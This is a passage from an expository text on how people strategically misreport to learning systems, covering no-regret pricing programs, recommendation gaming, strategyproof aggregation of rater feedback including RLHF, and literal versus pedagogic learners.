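In one example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output. Each has a cost of 0.5 per unit and uses a no-regret program to choose its output. In the long run, average play approaches the equilibrium for the costs the firms *report* to their programs.

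| Reported costs | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 0.5 (the truth) | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Firm 1 reports 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Both report 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If firm 1 reports a cost of 0.375, its program produces more than would be best against firm 2's current output. Firm 2's program learns to cut back, and firm 1's profit rises. The lie works as a commitment, because the outputs are the same as in a Stackelberg game in which firm 1 moves first. But firm 2 has the same incentive to lie. In equilibrium, both users report 0.4, and both firms earn less than if they had told the truth. Anyone inferring the firms' costs from their programs' behaviour would also get 0.4 instead of the true 0.5.

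The programs' no-regret guarantee doesn't capture this, and didn't protect the seller, because it doesn't account for how the other side would have reacted to a different strategy.

Lying does not always hurt both users. A firm with much lower costs than its rival can sometimes under-report them enough to drive the rival out of the market and increase its own profit. In games similar to matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, each user may gain by lying if the other tells the truth, but in equilibrium both get what they would have got by telling the truth. Kolumbus and Nisan also give an example in which lying leaves both users better off.

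A companion paper on auctions finds that learning software can reverse standard advice about honesty. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people who bid for themselves do best by bidding their true value, but users of bidding programs can gain by misreporting their value to the program. In a first-price auction, people who bid for themselves should bid below their value, but users do best by telling their programs the truth.

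## Users and raters who shape what a system learns about them

Some people supply preference data on purpose. A listener presses a "like" button to hear more songs like the one playing, and a rater compares two answers from a chatbot so that its developer can learn which answers people prefer. These people often want the system to reach a true conclusion, but they may still exaggerate some tastes and hide others. When several people train the same system, they may try to teach it different things.

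### Listeners who train their recommendations

Cen and colleagues built a music player to test whether people behave differently when they believe an algorithm is learning from them. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. Only the instructions varied. The player chose the songs at random, so nothing participants did affected what they heard during these sessions.

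The researchers told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The rest got no such information. The table shows how each instruction changed average behaviour in the second session.

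| Instruction | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes matter | +2.9 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Listening time matters | −3.0 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Expect personal recommendations | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

Participants who believed that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who believed that listening time mattered rated 6.4. A platform comparing the two groups might conclude that the first group felt more strongly about the music, although both groups heard random songs from the same collection.

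People who expected recommendations also spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to give more feedback.

Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. That would not explain why people who were told that listening time mattered cut back on likes, which their instructions did not mention. The evidence that people adjusted their listening time to suit the algorithm is weaker. Those who believed listening time mattered did not listen for longer or shorter on average, and their listening time varied only slightly more between songs (p = 0.06).

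In the survey that followed, one participant reported having "liked" a Blink-182 song they hated in order to hear more punk. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. An estimated half of participants, or slightly fewer, adapt their behaviour in daily life. This figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers ten times, and the share varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes similar tactics on other platforms, such as blocking keywords and ignoring posts the user liked.

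*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) criticises the common assumption that a user's reaction to an item doesn't depend on the algorithm that recommended it. If that assumption fails, a platform can misread its tests of a new algorithm. Users may click "like" more often because they prefer the new suggestions, or because they dislike them and are working harder to correct them.

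### When a minority avoids what everybody likes

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, show that this behaviour can do harm even if the platform wants only what its users want. In their model, a platform fixes a rule for turning viewing history into recommendations. A new user then watches some videos from a varied selection. The platform applies the rule to this history to choose all later recommendations, without accounting for the possibility that the user chose videos to influence them.

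Their main example has three types of video. Nearly everyone enjoys mainstream videos. A majority of users also enjoy a second type, a minority enjoy a third, and each group dislikes the other's type. In one version, 45% of users belong to the minority. The platform initially shows each user one video on average, equally likely to be of any type. Enjoying a video is worth 1, and well-matched recommendations afterwards are worth 1.8 in total. The platform recommends minority videos to anyone who has watched a minority video or has watched nothing, and majority videos to everyone else.

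Watching mainstream videos gives a minority user an average benefit of 0.33. But it also creates a 20% chance that the user's history will contain a mainstream video and no minority one, in which case the platform classifies them as a member of the majority. The average loss from this risk is 0.37, so minority users skip mainstream videos they would enjoy.

The resulting data support the platform's rule, because minority users never watch mainstream videos and the platform concludes that they dislike such videos. If everyone instead watched whatever they enjoyed, the platform would discover that mainstream videos suit both groups and could recommend them whenever it was unsure. Nobody would then have a reason to avoid them, so this is an equilibrium too. Both groups would be better off in it, with a payoff of 2.47 per user instead of 2.13 for the minority and 1.54 for the majority. The majority's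 payoff is so low in the first equilibrium because about half of them happen to watch nothing at the start and then get minority videos.

Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users will watch minority videos they do not enjoy. In their example this would not benefit those users, because the platform already recommends minority videos to users with an empty history. It could help them on a platform that recommended minority videos only after receiving positive evidence of minority tastes.

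The researchers also surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and nearly 60% reported doing something to influence their feed. About 30% said they would watch a wider range of videos if the app had a private mode, some to keep certain topics from filling their feed and others for privacy. The sample was small and older than TikTok's typical audience.

The model suggests several remedies, each with a drawback:

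- The platform can promise that watching mainstream videos will not affect recommendations. Minority users can then enjoy them, but the platform has less evidence about who belongs to which group.
- It can give the minority extra weight when it fits its model, which helps that group but may lead to more mistakes about others.
- It can start new users on videos that are both popular and informative, although the most popular videos are often the least informative.

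Buttons such as "not interested" avoid part of the problem, because users can send a message without giving up a video they would enjoy.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies a system that explores too little to learn what a minority of users likes. It finds conditions under which majority users can improve the system's recommendations by giving high ratings to the minority's favourite items.

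### Several raters and one result

On a recommendation platform, each user can get a different result. Raters who train a shared system have to accept the same one.

Suppose three raters say how formal a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 20. Their true opinions are 2, 5 and 9, and each wants the final setting to be as close as possible to their own opinion. If the developer takes the mean, honest reports lead to a setting of 5.33. But the third rater can raise the mean to 9 by reporting 20. If all three act strategically, the first two report 0, the third reports 20, and no rater can gain by changing their report.

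| Rule and behaviour | Reports | Setting | Sum of squared distances from true opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all honest | 2, 5, 9 | 5.33 | 24.7 |
| Mean, third rater strategic | 2, 5, 20 | 9 | 65.0 |
| Mean, all strategic | 0, 0, 20 | 6.67 | 30.0 |
| Median | 2, 5, 9 | 5 | 25.0 |

The median is *strategyproof*, meaning that no agent gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. The third rater can change the result only by reporting less than 5, which moves it further from the 9 they want. The first rater can only push it up, away from 2, and the second already has the setting they want.

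Using the median does little harm in this example, but the median ignores how far away the other opinions are. If the true opinions were 0, 0 and 20, the setting would be 0, however unhappy that made the third rater. The developer must also keep using the median after seeing the honest reports. If raters expect a switch to the mean, they will exaggerate again.

The same idea works for fitting a line. Suppose the developer wants formality to depend on a user's age, and asks three raters aged 20, who prefer settings of 2, 5 and 9, and three aged 60, who prefer 4, 7 and 15. Each rater cares about the setting for their own age. An ordinary regression line passes through the two means, 5.33 and 8.67, so any rater can move it by exaggerating. A *resistant line* passes through the two medians, 5 and 7, and no rater gains by lying. If ages vary within each group, the resistant line is the one whose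 median error is zero in both groups.

*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) extends this method to several features. Podimata treats such problems separately from strategic classification because the agents misreport the outcome the learner wants to predict rather than the features.

### Preference feedback for language models

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the learner estimates a numerical reward that would explain their choices, then trains the model to produce answers with high rewards. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want different things from the model. The learner estimates a reward for each rater and tries to maximize the average.

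In the standard model of such comparisons, a rater chooses answer A over answer B with probability

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers for that rater. If A's reward is higher by 1, the rater picks A 73% of the time. If it is higher by 5, the rater picks A 99% of the time. Raters can therefore exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than they otherwise would.

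Suppose option A is worth 0.5 to each of two raters, while option B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. With honest feedback, the learner picks A, because its total is 1 and B's is 0.75. If the first rater responds as if A were worthless to them, A's total falls to 0.5 and the learner picks B. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the value that one existing method would otherwise produce. In their example, everyone else prefers A, but one rater pretends to care intensely about a feature of B that matters to nobody. The learner then picks B, which is worth almost nothing to anyone. This requires the honest raters' preferences to be so weak that one exaggerated preference can outweigh them all. If their preferences were stronger, one dishonest rater would have less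 influence, because the model limits how strong any rater's preferences can appear.

Requiring strategyproofness can do just as much harm. With k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total value. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which shows that a voting rule must always follow the same voter if it can select any of three or more options and no voter ever gains by lying.

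For example, nine raters might value B at 1 and A at 0, while a tenth values A at 1 and B at almost 1. A rule that always follows the tenth rater picks A, which has a total value of 1, although B's total is almost 10. The median avoids this problem in the formality example because each rater prefers settings closer to their own opinion, whereas the theorem covers voters who may rank the options in any order.

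Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore add an assumption that makes a median possible. They describe each answer by features such as length and formality, and assume that the model can raise or lower the average level of each feature independently of the others. Their method works in three steps:

1. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, along with the uncertainty in that estimate.
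2. It takes the median across raters for each feature.
3. It gives every possible way of answering the lowest score consistent with the uncertainty, and picks the one whose lowest score is best.

Each feature then becomes a separate vote on whether to have more or less of it, so a rater cannot gain on one feature by lying about another. The assumption fails in the two-answer example, where the learner cannot please the first rater more without giving up everything the second one wants.

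Honesty is only approximately a rater's best strategy under this method, because a small error in estimating a weak preference can lead the learner to estimate that the rater wants less of a feature when they want more. A rater might exaggerate to prevent this. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so a hundred times as many comparisons cut it to a tenth. The comparisons must also cover every kind of answer the model might learn to give, because a rater could lie to steer it towards any of them.

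The bound on the method's loss contains a term that grows as k/√n, for k raters who each make n comparisons. Doubling the number of raters therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep this term constant. Another term shrinks as more raters join, because the median of their preferences is assumed to approach the mean. This holds if preferences are spread symmetrically but can fail otherwise. If two-thirds of raters value longer answers at 0.1 and the rest value them at −5, the median preference is for longer answers and the mean is strongly for shorter ones, however many raters there are.

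### A user who disagrees with the learner

In these models, the developer wants to serve the raters as a group. Aryal and colleagues instead apply their model of free reports to conflicts like the one between shoppers and a site that promotes its own products. A report is the dataset that the user hands over for training, and all that matters about it is which model it would produce if the learner took it at face value.

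In one example, a lender scores applicants on income and credit score. With the user's true data, the lender would give each feature a weight of 1/3, while the user wants both weights to be 0.1 higher. They agree that the two features should count equally but disagree about how generous the scores should be. If the disputed part of the ideal model is statistically independent of the rest, there is an equilibrium in which the user reveals the undisputed part exactly and reports the disputed part only in broad ranges.

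The formula for free messages applies to the disputed part. Raising both weights by 0.1 is a bias of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. If generosity, measured in the direction of the disagreement, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the user can credibly report only whether it is above or below about 0.22. The lender therefore learns the relative importance of the two features precisely but gets only a rough idea of how generous the scores should be.

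Without such structure, finding the user's best equilibrium is NP-hard when the model has several parameters. Random noise in training leads users with different ideal models to send different reports rather than report ranges, except at the two ends of the scale, where several send the same report. The noise also prevents the learner from reliably telling similar reports apart.

Aryal and colleagues simulated this with four real datasets and two kinds of model, comparing strategic reports with reports that the learner ignores. When they varied the size of the conflict, strategic reports gave the user a higher average payoff in all eight combinations of dataset and model, although in seven the gain was smaller than its standard deviation. When they varied the noise, users in the census data simulations did worse on average than if the learner had ignored their reports. The theory also assumes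 that each side knows what the other wants, whereas many of the TikTok users in the survey were guessing how the algorithm worked.

### People who teach

In some settings the agent and the learner have the same goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a person and a robot learner who receive identical payoffs, although only the person knows what those payoffs depend on. Because the person gains from being understood, they may choose an informative action even if another would be better for the task itself. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, computed solutions to such games and found that the person teaches and the robot interprets their actions as teaching, which produces better results for the person.

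But a robot may not know whether a person is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is safer to assume the person is literal or pedagogic. A *literal* person just does the task well, and a literal learner assumes people behave this way. A *pedagogic* person chooses actions that will inform a literal learner, and a pedagogic learner assumes people do this.

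In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, puts the chance that the grass is allowed at 1/3. A pedagogic robot puts it at zero, because it assumes the person would have crossed the grass if that were allowed.

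The table gives the average squared error of the robot's probability.

| Person | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs always have this ranking, apart from possible ties, when person and learner share the same payoff. The proof compares each row with the next:

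1. The pedagogic learner is the best response to a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal one cannot help.
2. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal person would, since teaching is meant to inform that learner.
3. The literal learner is the best response to a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic one cannot help.

Reading a teacher literally is therefore never worse than reading a literal person as a teacher, but literal reading is not the better choice in every population. In the grass example, a pedagogic robot has a lower average error than a literal one if more than 60% of people teach. A robot given the share of teachers could do better than both by using that share in Bayes' rule.

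Milli and Dragan tested the two learners on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, each of which was either safe or lost participants 2 points per step. The learner had to infer from a participant's path which colours were safe. One condition rewarded participants only for their own points. In the other, participants knew that another person would watch their path and then play on a different grid, and they also earned a bonus for that person's points. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours, and they sometimes looped over safe tiles.

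As the theory predicts, the pedagogic learner did worse with literal participants than the literal learner did with teachers. But even with the teachers, the literal learner did slightly, though not statistically significantly, better than the pedagogic learner. One reason is that the pedagogic model fit only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. An accuracy of 90% would still have beaten the literal learner, so the real teachers must also have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways.

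A model that predicts behaviour better will not necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan construct a case in which the model that predicts people's actions more accurately is worse at inferring their goals. The learner starts with a wrong estimate of how common each goal is, and the less accurate model happens to offset that mistake.

The ranking can reverse when interests conflict, because the second step of the proof fails and what helps the agent may hurt the learner. In the shop where high-value buyers can pose as low-value ones, a seller who takes signals literally earns 7 per buyer if buyers are honest but only 4 if they are strategic. A seller who expects posing, and charges 10 after half of the "low" signals, earns 6 if buyers turn out to be honest. That mistake costs 1 per buyer, whereas the literal seller earns 3 less per buyer from strategic buyers than from honest ones.
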